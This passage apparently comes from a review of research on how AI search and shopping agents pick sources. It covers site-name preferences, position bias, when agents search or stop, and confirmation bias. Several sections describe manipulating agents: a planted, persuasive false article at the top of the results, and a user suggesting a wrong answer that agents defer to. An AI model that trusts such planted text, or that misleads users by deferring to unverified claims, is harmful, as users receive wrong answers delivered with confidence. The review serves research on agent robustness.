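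Song and colleagues tested whether a preference for a site can outweigh quality. They looked at pairs in which one item met the same requirements as the other plus one more, and counted the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the weaker item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent chose the weaker item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). The figure was 19% when both sites were neutral and 2% when the better item came from the preferred site.

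The 68% is not an error rate, because the list of requirements leaves out things users care about. In shopping, the frequent sites that most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram. A user who asks for a shirt probably wants a page that sells one, so an agent may serve that user well by passing over a YouTube video about the right shirt, even if the video's description mentions more of the required features.

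Results for neutral sites support this reading. In shopping, agents chose a weaker item from a neutral site over a better item from an avoided site 71% of the time at the median across models. But they chose a weaker item from a preferred site over a better item from a neutral site only 35% of the time, compared with about 20% when both sites were neutral. Agents seem to give preferred sites an advantage over neutral ones, but it is much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

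The judge also counted a requirement as met only if the title or snippet showed it, so a "weaker" item may have every feature the user wanted but a snippet that omits one. Because the preference scores and these comparisons come from the same runs, any unmeasured quality that made a site's items attractive would affect both.

### Is it the name or the item?

Song and colleagues used two further experiments to isolate the effect of the label. In the first, they removed the web addresses from the earlier results pages and replaced each site's name in its own title and snippet with "the website". Eleven of the twelve models then chose again. On average, preferred sites scored 5.8 points higher on the original pages than on the edited ones, and avoided sites scored 5.9 points lower.

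Part of this change could be a statistical artefact, because the researchers chose the preferred and avoided sites based on the original choices, and extreme scores tend to shrink when measured again. But for nine of the eleven models, restoring the web address alone accounted for over 80% of the change. The runs with and without the address were both new, so this comparison shows that the address does affect what agents select.

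The site's name probably isn't the whole explanation. A change of about 6 points is small compared with the typical scores of 15 and 18 among frequent sites, although the two sets of averages cover different sites. Some of the remainder may reflect real differences between the items, and some may come from clues that the researchers couldn't remove. For example, a snippet that lists a "condition", a "quantity" and an "item number" looks like eBay even without the name.

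In the second experiment, the researchers swapped the web addresses within matched pairs of items, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site. The agent had to choose exactly one item from each pair. Each item appeared under both addresses and in both positions, so an agent that ignored the addresses would have picked each one half the time, however much it liked one of the items.

All twelve models picked the preferred address more often than the other in all three domains. In shopping, the difference in how often they picked each address ranged from 19 points for GPT-5.4 nano to 65 points for Llama 4 Maverick. In 82% of its choices, Llama 4 Maverick picked whichever product had the preferred address. The differences were smaller for papers (9 to 21 points) and hotels (3 to 24 points), and for three models the hotel result could be due to chance.

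The results with swapped addresses are good evidence that labels influence choices, but they don't show that the influence is a mistake. The swap gave the agent false information, and a careful person who believed that a listing was on Walmart's site rather than Facebook might also choose it for that reason. The agent was also forced to choose, so it may have used the label to break a tie between items it found equally good.

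### Two ways a preference can arise

Song and colleagues suspected that models learn to use the source as a shortcut. If a site's products are usually better, a model can do well in training by favouring the site without checking each product. To test this, they trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the better of two responses to the same request.

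The training data contained 5,000 pairs of real products, in which one product met exactly one more of the user's requirements than the other. The researchers replaced the real shops with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis, so that the models would start without a preference. The better product counted as the correct choice whichever shop it came from. The researchers varied how often the better product was labelled Kelto.

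The models then chose between products that met the same requirements. When Kelto (or its counterpart in two other pairs of invented shops) had carried the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models chose its product 70 to 75% of the time. That fell to about 50% when the training pairs were evenly split, and to 25 to 29% when the shop had carried the better product in only 20% of them. The association created a preference even though the training never rewarded a choice for its source and the product descriptions contained what the models needed to choose correctly.

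This preference has a rational basis, because Kelto had the better product four times out of five in the models' training. When the descriptions don't show which product is better, Kelto is the best guess for a model that expects that pattern to continue. That expectation was wrong in the test, where neither shop had an advantage.

The experiment shows that training can produce a source preference, but not that it produced the preferences in commercial models. Song and colleagues have some indirect evidence that it did. Among the twenty sites that each model saw most often, sites whose items met more of the users' requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores. The correlation was 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers (1 would be a perfect match). Models could have learned these preferences from training data with the same tendency, but nobody outside the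 companies can check this.

Song and colleagues identified missing information as another possible cause. In one example, a user wanted a Star Wars shirt for under $50, and the agent had to choose between an eBay listing and a Walmart listing, neither of which showed a price. It picked Walmart's, writing that "typical Walmart pricing" made it more likely to meet the limit. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably explain its choice, so they tested the explanation by adding the same acceptable price to both listings.

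### What reduces the preference

The table shows the share of cases in which each of five models chose the preferred retailer's product, both in that test and after each of two instructions. One instruction was that a site's address has no relation to the product's price. The other was that the retailer the agent tends to avoid is usually cheap. The models that responded most to the added price are listed first.

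| Model | No intervention | Same price added | Told address is irrelevant to price | Told avoided retailer is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |

Adding the price reduced the preference in every model, so assumptions about price explain part of it, but how much varies widely between models. When both products had the same price, Tulu 3, a small open model, lost most of its preference and chose the preferred retailer 59% of the time. Qwen3.5 still chose it about 94% of the time. Something else explains most of Qwen3.5's preference, which could be other missing details, real differences between the products, or the retailer's name itself.

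Telling the agent that the address is irrelevant had almost no effect, like Khan and colleagues' instruction not to favour any source. Dai and colleagues asked models to keep their answers and citations unbiased, and in another version to analyse the political bias of each passage first. Both instructions increased the left-leaning slant in nearly all cases.

Instructions work better when they give the agent something to look for. Telling the models that the avoided retailer is cheap reduced the preference in all five, by 7 to 23 points. Khan and colleagues found a similar effect when models chose between Amazon sellers of the same product. GPT-4.1 nano chose the cheapest seller in 70% of cases when told to prioritise price, up from 48%. Telling a model that the avoided retailer is cheap is a poor remedy in practice, though, because a developer would have to know which retailer each model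 avoids, and the claim may be false.

Training is a more direct way to reduce a model's preference for a site. Before extra training, the three models in the Kelto experiment chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54 to 63% of the time when the products met the same requirements. Song and colleagues then trained them on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, and the figure fell to between 50 and 52%. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of training pairs, the figure fell to between 18 and 25%, so training can also overcorrect. The tests covered only these four shops and don't show whether balancing the training data for a few shops would change a model's preferences among others.

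*Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (Park and Kim, 2025) reports a method that reduces the effect of news outlets' names. Developers could also hide the names, but Dai and colleagues advise against it. Without the names, a model loses a clue that helps it tell reputable journalism from unverified sites, and it may become easier to fool with planted text.

### When is it reasonable to rely on reputation?

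Reputation is often useful, and an agent that ignored it would sometimes choose worse. Suppose a user wants a lamp for under $50, and the agent finds one at each of two shops, with no price shown. If 80% of such lamps cost less than $50 at the first shop and only 60% do at the second, the agent should choose the first. But if both listings give a price of $40, the first shop's reputation for low prices no longer matters. Under Bayes' rule, once the agent has seen the price, the shop's name has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim "this lamp costs less than $50".

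The name may still help predict other things, such as late deliveries or counterfeit goods. So an agent can reasonably rely on a source's reputation to the extent that it predicts something the user cares about and the agent can't see directly. By this standard, the preference for the *New England Journal of Medicine* on medical questions but not on computer vision is sensible. Some preference for sites whose items usually meet users' requirements is also sensible if the snippets are incomplete.

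Agents have more reason to use a source's reputation when reading news than when shopping. The publisher's record of accuracy matters because an article can't show by itself that its claims are true, whereas a snippet can show that a shirt is machine washable. Agents may give that record too little weight. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues in a memo that models currently can't tell state-aligned outlets from journalistic ones when they suggest citations.

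The political experiments can't show whether favouring certain outlets made the answers better or worse, because neither Khan and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues measured which articles were more accurate. Khan and colleagues say they take no position on whether the preferences are desirable. An outlet's political leaning doesn't measure its accuracy, but the two could be correlated in either direction, and an experiment would need independent fact-checks of the articles to find out. In many of Dai and colleagues' questions, the choice of outlet may hardly matter to the reader. In one, CNN Business and Fox Business both reported that the American economy had added 216,000 jobs, so either citation would have supported the answer.

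The clearest evidence that models misuse reputation is that they respond differently to labels that carry the same information. Khan and colleagues found that small models treat Associated Press Fact Check differently depending on whether it is identified by its name or its handle, though it is equally reliable either way. The models also respond differently to the same outlet's age when the label expresses it in another way. Newer models may not share these faults.

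Among the newer models, Qwen3.5's 94% after the researchers added equal prices may reflect too much reliance on the label, but it isn't conclusive, since the products could differ in other ways. The advantage of preferred shops over neutral ones in shopping, 35% against about 20%, is probably better evidence, because the difference between a shop and a social network explains less of it. Still, the agents saw only snippets. A sound agent should rely less on the label when it can open the pages and read the missing details, but Song and colleagues' design couldn't test whether agents do.

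An agent's preference for one site can harm other sites even when it doesn't harm users. If two hotels suit a traveller equally well and the agent always books through the same site, the traveller loses nothing, but the other site loses every such booking. Song and colleagues warn that the effect could grow if agents' selections become training data for later models. The Kelto experiment gives some reason to take this warning seriously. If the people or programs that label the training data favour one site when two items are equally good, that site will appear with the "better" response more often than it should, and the next model can learn to favour it.

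## When does an agent search, what does it open first, and when does it stop?

Searching takes time and money, so a sensible agent answers from memory unless it is unsure. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested whether models do this. They asked seven models trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII officially recognised as Christian in 1592, and recorded each model's confidence, both as the figure it wrote and as the probability it assigned to its answer. In a separate conversation, they asked the same question and offered a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct and told the model to use it only if it was unsure.

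Pal and colleagues checked whether each model searched more often when its confidence was lower. They didn't set a threshold for being unsure, because models may differ in how much doubt that takes. They scored each model from −1 to +1, where +1 means searching always became more common as confidence fell and 0 means the two were unrelated. Most scores were positive but well below 1. Some were close to 0, including Mistral Small's when based on its written confidence. Models often failed to search even when their confidence was near zero.

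The score reflects the order of the search rates but not their size. A model that searched on 1% of the questions it was sure about and 3% of the others could still score +1. A model that searched for nearly everything could get a low score because of small random differences in its search rates.

Pal and colleagues also ran experiments on betting and on users who challenge an answer. Across these and the search experiment, well-calibrated models were barely more consistent than others (an average correlation of 0.17). In the search experiment alone, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.69, depending on how confidence was measured. Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give little support to the idea that calibration is irrelevant to the decision to search.

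*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap in the decision whether to answer. Models kept answering when wrong answers carried heavy penalties, although their stated confidence was often a useful guide to whether they were right. Declining questions based on that confidence would have avoided large losses. Stronger models may do better, because Smolin and Wilder could largely predict such models' decisions from their stated probabilities. However, their study didn't include the decision to search.

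### Searching too little and too much

An agent decides for itself when to stop searching unless it reaches a step limit, as in the simple design that *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) describes. When it decides for itself, it can stop too early or too late.

*MetaRAG* (2026) defines under-searching, or stopping too early, as answering when the evidence found is insufficient or lacks a necessary fact, or misusing evidence in a way that should have led the agent to search again. A high rate of under-searching by this definition doesn't prove that more searching would help, because some of the errors may lie in how the agent reads. The researchers also ask the agent whether it knows enough to answer confidently, yes or no. An agent that replies "no" and then answers anyway has a different problem from one that wrongly replies "yes".

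*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) examines the opposite error, searching more than necessary. In one of its analyses, accuracy rose until about seven searches and then fell, while the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) used per correct answer rose throughout, from 722 to over 9,000. To estimate how many searches were unnecessary, the paper cuts the searching short at different points and finds the earliest one at which the model answers correctly. If an agent averages six searches but could have answered correctly after an average of four, it has over-searched by 50%.

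This method relies on hindsight. An agent that reaches the right answer after four searches doesn't yet know it is right, so a fifth search may be a reasonable check. The method would also count a lucky guess after one search as the best place to stop. The researchers use the method only as a demonstration, and prefer tokens per correct answer as their main measure.

### How training can produce both habits

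Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, and training makes it more likely to act as it did in the attempts that received higher rewards. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, however many searches the agent used.

Suppose a model would answer a question correctly 95% of the time from memory and 97% of the time after one search. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and searching has no penalty, training favours searching, even though it adds only about one correct answer in fifty. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, searching once would earn 0.92 on average, so the model would do better to rely on memory, which earns 0.95. On a harder question, where the model is right 40% of the time from memory and 85% after one search, searching would still be better, at 0.80 against 0.40.

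*SAAS* (2026) reports that models trained only on outcomes searched for every question they could have answered from memory. A training method designed to discourage unnecessary searches reduced this to an average of 60.6% of those questions. Models trained this way also made fewer redundant searches once they had started.

The same reward can also give an agent little reason to check what it finds. If the first article it opens is right 98% of the time in training, reading more can raise its average reward by at most 0.02, so the agent might search for everything and still trust the first plausible page. A reward of 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" also encourages guessing, because a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

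### Which items do agents pick from a list?

The order of items on a results page can affect which one an agent picks. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured this in a mock online shop. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy one product that would suit a typical person. The page showed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they created 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, and estimated how much each factor affected the choice.

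The researchers' estimates imply that if eight identical products were on offer, the top row would get 77% of purchases with Claude Sonnet 4, 74% with GPT-4.1 and 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 50% if position made no difference. For Claude, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row would raise its chance of selection from 4.5% to about 25%. A seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales through Claude or GPT-4.1, but could raise it by only about 17% with Gemini.

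GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the leftmost column of the page, Claude the two in the middle, and Gemini the two on the right. When the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini the third. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

Some preference for highly ranked items is reasonable, because shops and search engines usually try to put better matches first, and nobody told the agents that this order was random. Rank can hint at qualities the agent can't see, much like a source's reputation. But that doesn't explain preferring the third item in a list to the first. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash also switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, which looks more like an accident of training than a judgement about how shops arrange their products.

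Position effects also appear in some longer lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 candidates and found that their choices clustered near the beginning, particularly for smaller models. The pattern remained when the researchers reversed the numbering, so the models were responding to the order of the items, not to low numbers. But in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models showed little position bias when choosing from 48 songs in random order, and people showed more than those models did.

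All three studies measured which item a model selected. Opening the top result first does little harm if the agent then reads others, so the effect on its answer depends on when it stops.

### One false article at the top

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested what happens when the top result is false but the agent can keep looking. It used GPT-5 to generate four invented worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The test had 587 questions about these worlds, after removing any that GPT-5 answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without searching.

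Six OpenAI models answered each question ten times under normal conditions and ten times with one added article. A search returned ten results, each with a title, snippet and site name, and the agent could open any of them in full. It could search and read for up to 100 rounds. The prompt told it to be sceptical, warned that some articles might contain fabrications, and recommended comparing sources.

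In one question, the agent has to find the maximum penalty for using an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets under a fictional law. The correct answer is $2.5 million per violation, and at least four articles on different sites give that figure. In the test condition, an article titled "What the Treasury Doesn't Want You to Know" appeared at the top of the first results page, just above the other articles. It put the penalty at $8.7 million, cited an invented study, and described the $2.5 million figure as a common mistake taken from an early draft.

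The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

| Model | Normal search | False article at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two smallest models answered almost no questions correctly even without the false article, so their results don't show its effect. For the other four, accuracy fell by 23 to 47 percentage points. These figures count all wrong answers alike, so they don't show how many repeated the false claim.

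The models stayed highly confident as their accuracy fell. On the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

Shah and Ozgur also gave 50 questions from one world to human participants, who used the same search tool. Participants answered 98% correctly under normal conditions and 93% with the false article. The test was meant to show that the questions were answerable, and it does. It is weaker evidence that people resist false articles better than models do, because participants answered each question under both conditions, with other questions in between. Someone who saw the normal version first could have remembered the answer, which would make the false article seem less harmful.

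### Did the agents stop too early?

An agent that notices a conflict between its sources should usually look further. But GPT-5 made hardly any more tool calls when the first result was a false article that contradicted the rest, averaging 6.61 compared with 6.45 under normal conditions, although it had plenty of calls left. These averages combine searches and articles read, so they don't show how many documents the model opened.

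GPT-4o stopped too early on the penalty question, after a single search. Shah and Ozgur suggest that training may have taught models to read the top result and answer, which works well when search results are reliable. Their explanation fits the reward calculation above, but they didn't test it.

Stopping early can't account for all of GPT-5's errors. With the false article present, it got about 82% of the questions wrong but made fewer than five calls on only 38%, so at least 44% of its attempts failed after five or more calls. Five calls could still include several searches and only one article, but in some runs on the penalty question GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still answered $8.7 million. In another case it made 162 calls to put regulatory events in order and still got the order wrong. Requiring agents like this to read more sources may therefore reduce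 errors less than one would expect from how few searches they make.

It is also unclear how much of the damage came from the article's position, because the false article was both first and persuasive. Shah and Ozgur generated each false article for the topic of the question, with precise figures and fabricated evidence. The article in the penalty example also gave the agent a reason to dismiss the truthful sources. If the agent believed that the $2.5 million figure was a widespread mistake, finding it on four other sites would hardly count against the $8.7 million claim. The researchers never placed the same article lower on the page, and they present the effect of position as a hypothesis. Their results show that a tailored false article at the top is enough to mislead these models, but an ordinary false article there might do much less damage.

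### Do newer models have the same problem?

The models in Synthetic Web date from 2024 and 2025. Xiao and Yu tested newer ones in worlds like the Stellenbrook example. Their matched runs differ only in the order of the correct and the wrong document on the first page, which isolates the effect of position.

Placing the wrong document first made wrong answers more common in all nine models in the table below. The table omits Fable 5 because missing responses made its result unreliable. The last two columns cover only the trials in which the wrong document came first.

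| Model | Increase in wrong answers when the wrong document is first | Opened the correct document | Wrong after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 7.6 points | 96% | 4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 points | 83% | 34% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 points | 95% | 16% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 points | 88% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 points | 29% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 points | 99% | 41% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 points | 80% | 22% |
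| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 points | 97% | 69% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 points | 91% | 66% |

Most models opened the correct document when it was lower on the page. The exception was Opus 5, which opened it in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those trials, but it did in 43% of the others. The search snippets often revealed a name, so Opus 5 may sometimes have answered from the results page alone. Getting it to open both documents might therefore reduce its errors.

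It would do little for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already opened the correct document in nearly every trial and still usually gave the wrong answer. A model that opened one document on each side, as in the Stellenbrook run, had balanced evidence, so these wrong answers reflect less badly on the model than they seem to. GLM-5's error rate was low partly because it often declined to choose. GPT-5.6 Sol usually chose, and swapping the order of the results often changed which name it gave.

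These results suggest that newer models are still sensitive to position, even without the elaborate persuasion in Synthetic Web. They are weaker evidence about when models stop, because a model that accepts the first name when it has only three calls might look for more evidence if it had the 100 rounds that Shah and Ozgur allowed.

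## Do agents look for evidence against what they already think?

An agent may keep a wrong answer it already favours because it doesn't look for evidence against that answer (a fault of selection), or because it finds such evidence but gives it too little weight (a fault of interpretation). People call both confirmation bias.

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason studied how people select evidence, using a puzzle that left them almost nothing to interpret. He told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. After each proposal they heard only yes or no. The rule was that the numbers increase. Suppose a participant guesses that the numbers go up by two. Trying 8-10-12 gets a yes, but that triple fits both the guess and the true rule, so the answer doesn't show which is right. Trying 1-2-3 also gets a yes, which refutes the guess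 because those numbers go up by one.

The six participants whose first announced rule was correct had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it. The ratio was 0.24 among the others, fifteen of whom found the rule later.

Proposing triples that fit the guess isn't always a mistake, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "numbers that go up by two", then 1-2-3 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes the guess. Such triples can't show that the guess is wrong when the true rule is broader than the guess, because they all get a yes.

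### How language models test a guess

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of this puzzle to eight language models. They ran three of the models both with and without a reasoning step before each reply, for eleven settings in total. Each game started with a triple that fitted four rules, one of which was the hidden rule. In −9, 55, −71, for example, all the numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one number is a multiple of three. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its guess at the rule, proposed a triple, and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. A program checked whether each triple fitted the model's latest guess.

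In every setting, the model proposed more triples that fitted its guess than triples that broke it. The ratio of triples that broke the guess to triples that fitted it ranged from 0.14 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning (about one triple in eight broke the guess) to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B without reasoning. Qwen3-8B without reasoning solved the fewest games (6%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most (73%). All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may test their guesses differently.

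Settings with higher ratios also tended to solve more games. But the choice of tests can't fully explain this, because reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Some of the correlation may also come from success affecting the ratio. Jhaveri and colleagues stopped counting a game's tests once the model guessed correctly, so unsolved games contributed all 45. A model stuck on a wrong guess therefore had many more rounds to repeat the same kind of test.

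### What happens when models test differently?

Experiments that change how a model tests its guesses are better evidence than comparisons between models. Jhaveri and colleagues gave models two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Dual-Goal" asks for two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all other triples, called MED. A triple that breaks the model's guess about DAX then becomes an example of MED, whose rule the model is also trying to find. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick a feature of an earlier triple and try a triple with the opposite feature.

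When the models had a reasoning step, average success rose from 42% to 57% with the Dual-Goal instruction and to 55% with Think-in-Opposites, and the models tried to disprove their guesses more often. Without a reasoning step, Dual-Goal lowered success from 19% to 13%, Think-in-Opposites raised it to 25%, and neither clearly changed how often the models tried to disprove their guesses. The average improvement from 42% to 56% reported in the paper's summary covers only the settings with reasoning.

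A further check shows that testing more triples that don't fit the current guess isn't enough to improve success. The researchers gave three of the Qwen models a list of twelve possible rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Think-in-Opposites more than doubled Qwen3-14B's ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success stayed at 79%. Expected information gain makes this less surprising, because the twelve rules carry 3.6 bits of uncertainty and four yes-or-no replies can supply at most 4 bits. To get close to that maximum, each test has to split the remaining rules roughly in half, whether or not the triple fits the current guess.

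Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to choose the kind of tests that the Think-in-Opposites instruction produces, without needing the instruction. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to 64%. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 59% when trained on the larger model's tests, but its gain from training on its own tests could have been due to chance.

The trained 32B model also did better at a different puzzle, in which it had to find out which objects switch on a machine. It solved 77% instead of 57%. The 8B models showed no clear gain on this puzzle. The habit can carry over to another puzzle, at least in a larger model.

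None of these models had to find documents. Every proposal in the puzzle got a truthful answer, whereas a search tool returns whatever best matches the query. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews research on people and attributes the bias to the combination of a search strategy and its environment. People who word a query around a belief they favour get results that match the query, usually without noticing that the sample is skewed, and an agent could make the same mistake.

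### Planting a wrong answer before the search

Xiao and Yu tested this in invented worlds like the Stellenbrook one. They built 1,000 worlds with 19 to 29 documents each for all their experiments. The program that wrote the documents also recorded which answer each one supported, so the researchers could classify the documents an agent found and opened without asking anyone to judge the text. They tested ten models from five developers, with a fixed number of tool calls for each type of experiment.

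The experiment used 200 worlds, each with three documents supporting the correct answer and three supporting a wrong one. One question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Firsthand records named Dagny Vantiel, while later records named Maren Corvane. An agent that read both sides therefore had a reason to prefer Vantiel, even though each name was supported by the same number of documents.

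Each agent had eight calls to divide between searching and opening documents. In one version, it received only the question. In another, the user also said they believed the answer was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The documents were the same in both versions.

Xiao and Yu then recorded whether any counter-evidence, meaning documents that named Vantiel, appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened any of it, and whether the agent still gave the wrong answer afterwards. Each pair of figures in the table compares the version without a planted name to the version with the wrong name. The last column covers only the trials in which the agent opened counter-evidence.

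| Model | Change in accuracy | Counter-evidence surfaced | Counter-evidence opened | Wrong name after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 points | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 points | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 points | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 points | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
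| GLM-5 | −21.2 points | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 points | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 points | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | +2.0 points | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Opus 5 | +2.0 points | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

The table again omits Fable 5 because of missing responses.

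### Where each model went wrong

GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol were misled almost entirely because they never saw the counter-evidence. After the user named Corvane, documents naming Vantiel surfaced in only about a fifth of Luna's trials, a drop of 55.5 points. When counter-evidence did surface, Luna opened it in nearly every trial, and after reading it was no more likely than before to give the wrong name. Sol followed the same pattern and never gave the wrong name after opening a document that contradicted it.

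With the wrong name planted, Qwen3-Next usually had counter-evidence on its results page but didn't open it. Compared with trials without a planted name, the share of trials where counter-evidence surfaced fell by 9.5 percentage points, while the share where the model opened any fell by 32.5. When some had surfaced, the model opened it in 77% of trials without a planted name and 39% with the wrong one.

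MiniMax M2.5 still opened counter-evidence in about two thirds of trials, but in 45% of those it gave the wrong name, up from 23%. These cases account for about 13 of the 21.5 points of accuracy it lost. GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 also lost accuracy mainly after opening the opposing documents. The models seem to have misinterpreted the evidence, though the comparison is imperfect because the trials in which a model opened counter-evidence weren't the same in both versions.

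Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 showed no detectable effect. For Opus 5 and Sonnet 4.6, the results were precise enough to rule out a loss of more than about 5 points. However, the order of the documents did affect Opus 5's answers when it had only three calls, so a bad start can still affect it.

When no name was planted, seven of the nine models surfaced counter-evidence in almost the same share of worlds, about 75 or 76%. Their first queries were probably similar, and the search tool always ranks documents the same way for a given query. So in about a quarter of the worlds, even an agent with no hypothesis usually missed the documents that supported the correct answer. Six of the documents in each world were relevant and the agent had eight calls, so it could have found some of those it missed by searching again.

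Studies of agents doing scientific work report errors of interpretation more like MiniMax's. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), agents ignored evidence in 68% of the logged runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed or reversed the data behind a question and found that agents often kept their original answer. Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy, but only 41% on a measure that accounts for whether the answer depended on the evidence. Agents responded more to reversed data when gene names were hidden, which suggests that they had been relying on prior knowledge of those genes. Prior knowledge can't explain MiniMax's errors, because no model had seen the Tannerholt Meridian Tables before.

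### Bias, trust in the user or a keyword match?

An agent can end up with one-sided evidence without preferring evidence that agrees with it. Luna included the name Corvane in 79% of its queries when the name had been planted, compared with 14% when it had not. Because the search tool matched keywords, these queries returned more of the documents that named Corvane. The share of Luna's searches whose results leaned towards the wrong answer rose from 40% to 84%.

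Putting the name in a query is a natural way to check a claim about that person, so it needn't reflect a wish to confirm the claim. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't separate a preference for confirmation from the effect of repeating the name. Opus 5 also used the planted name more often, in 29% of its queries compared with 16%, but found as much counter-evidence as before, so repeating the name doesn't always lead to failure. A search engine that matches meaning as well as words might have shown Luna both authors.

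Query wording explains less of the other models' behavior. Qwen3-Next passed over counter-evidence that was already on its results page, and MiniMax opened the counter-evidence but still gave the wrong name.

Another possible reason is that the agents trusted the user. Some trust is reasonable, because a user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose that users who offer a tentative answer are right 70% of the time, and that each document has a weight of three, as in the Stellenbrook example. After reading one document that names Corvane, an agent that hasn't heard the user's opinion is 75% sure. An agent whose user suggested Corvane started at odds of 7 to 3, so the same document brings it to 7 to 1, or 87.5%. If both stop searching once they are 85% sure, only the first agent keeps searching, and the second looks at less counter-evidence because it trusted the user.

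In another version of the experiment, the user suggested the correct name, and accuracy rose by between 2.0 and 30.5 points compared with no suggestion. Luna gained the most from a correct suggestion and also lost the most from a wrong one. In a further version, Xiao and Yu instead told agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only change they could distinguish from chance was an improvement.

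The smaller effect of the agents' own hypotheses fits better with trust in the user than with a general tendency to defend what they already think. But this is weak evidence, because the agents knew nothing about these invented people and their initial hypotheses may have been too vague to give them much to defend.

A method in *BASIL* (2025) could help separate these possibilities. It measures a model's stated probability when an unnamed third party holds a belief and when the user holds the same belief. The difference shows how much the model responds to the user in particular. If Luna searched just as one-sidedly when the suggestion came from a third party, deference to the user couldn't explain it, although Luna might still be treating the suggestion as evidence.

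How much weight a user's suggestion deserves depends on the task. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) argues that in technical diagnosis, an agent should treat a user's unverified explanation as a possible cause to investigate, not as an observation that supports that cause. This seems right when the user is guessing why a machine failed. But when a user remembers reading the answer somewhere, the memory is some evidence. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, though, the user said they weren't sure and asked for a check, so an agent that settles the question largely by trusting the user hasn't done what the user wanted.

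### Telling agents to look for the other side

Xiao and Yu tried two additions to the agents' instructions, using six of the models and only the version with the wrong name. One was to search explicitly for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. The other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The table shows how each instruction changed, in percentage points, the share of trials in which the agent opened counter-evidence and the share it answered correctly.

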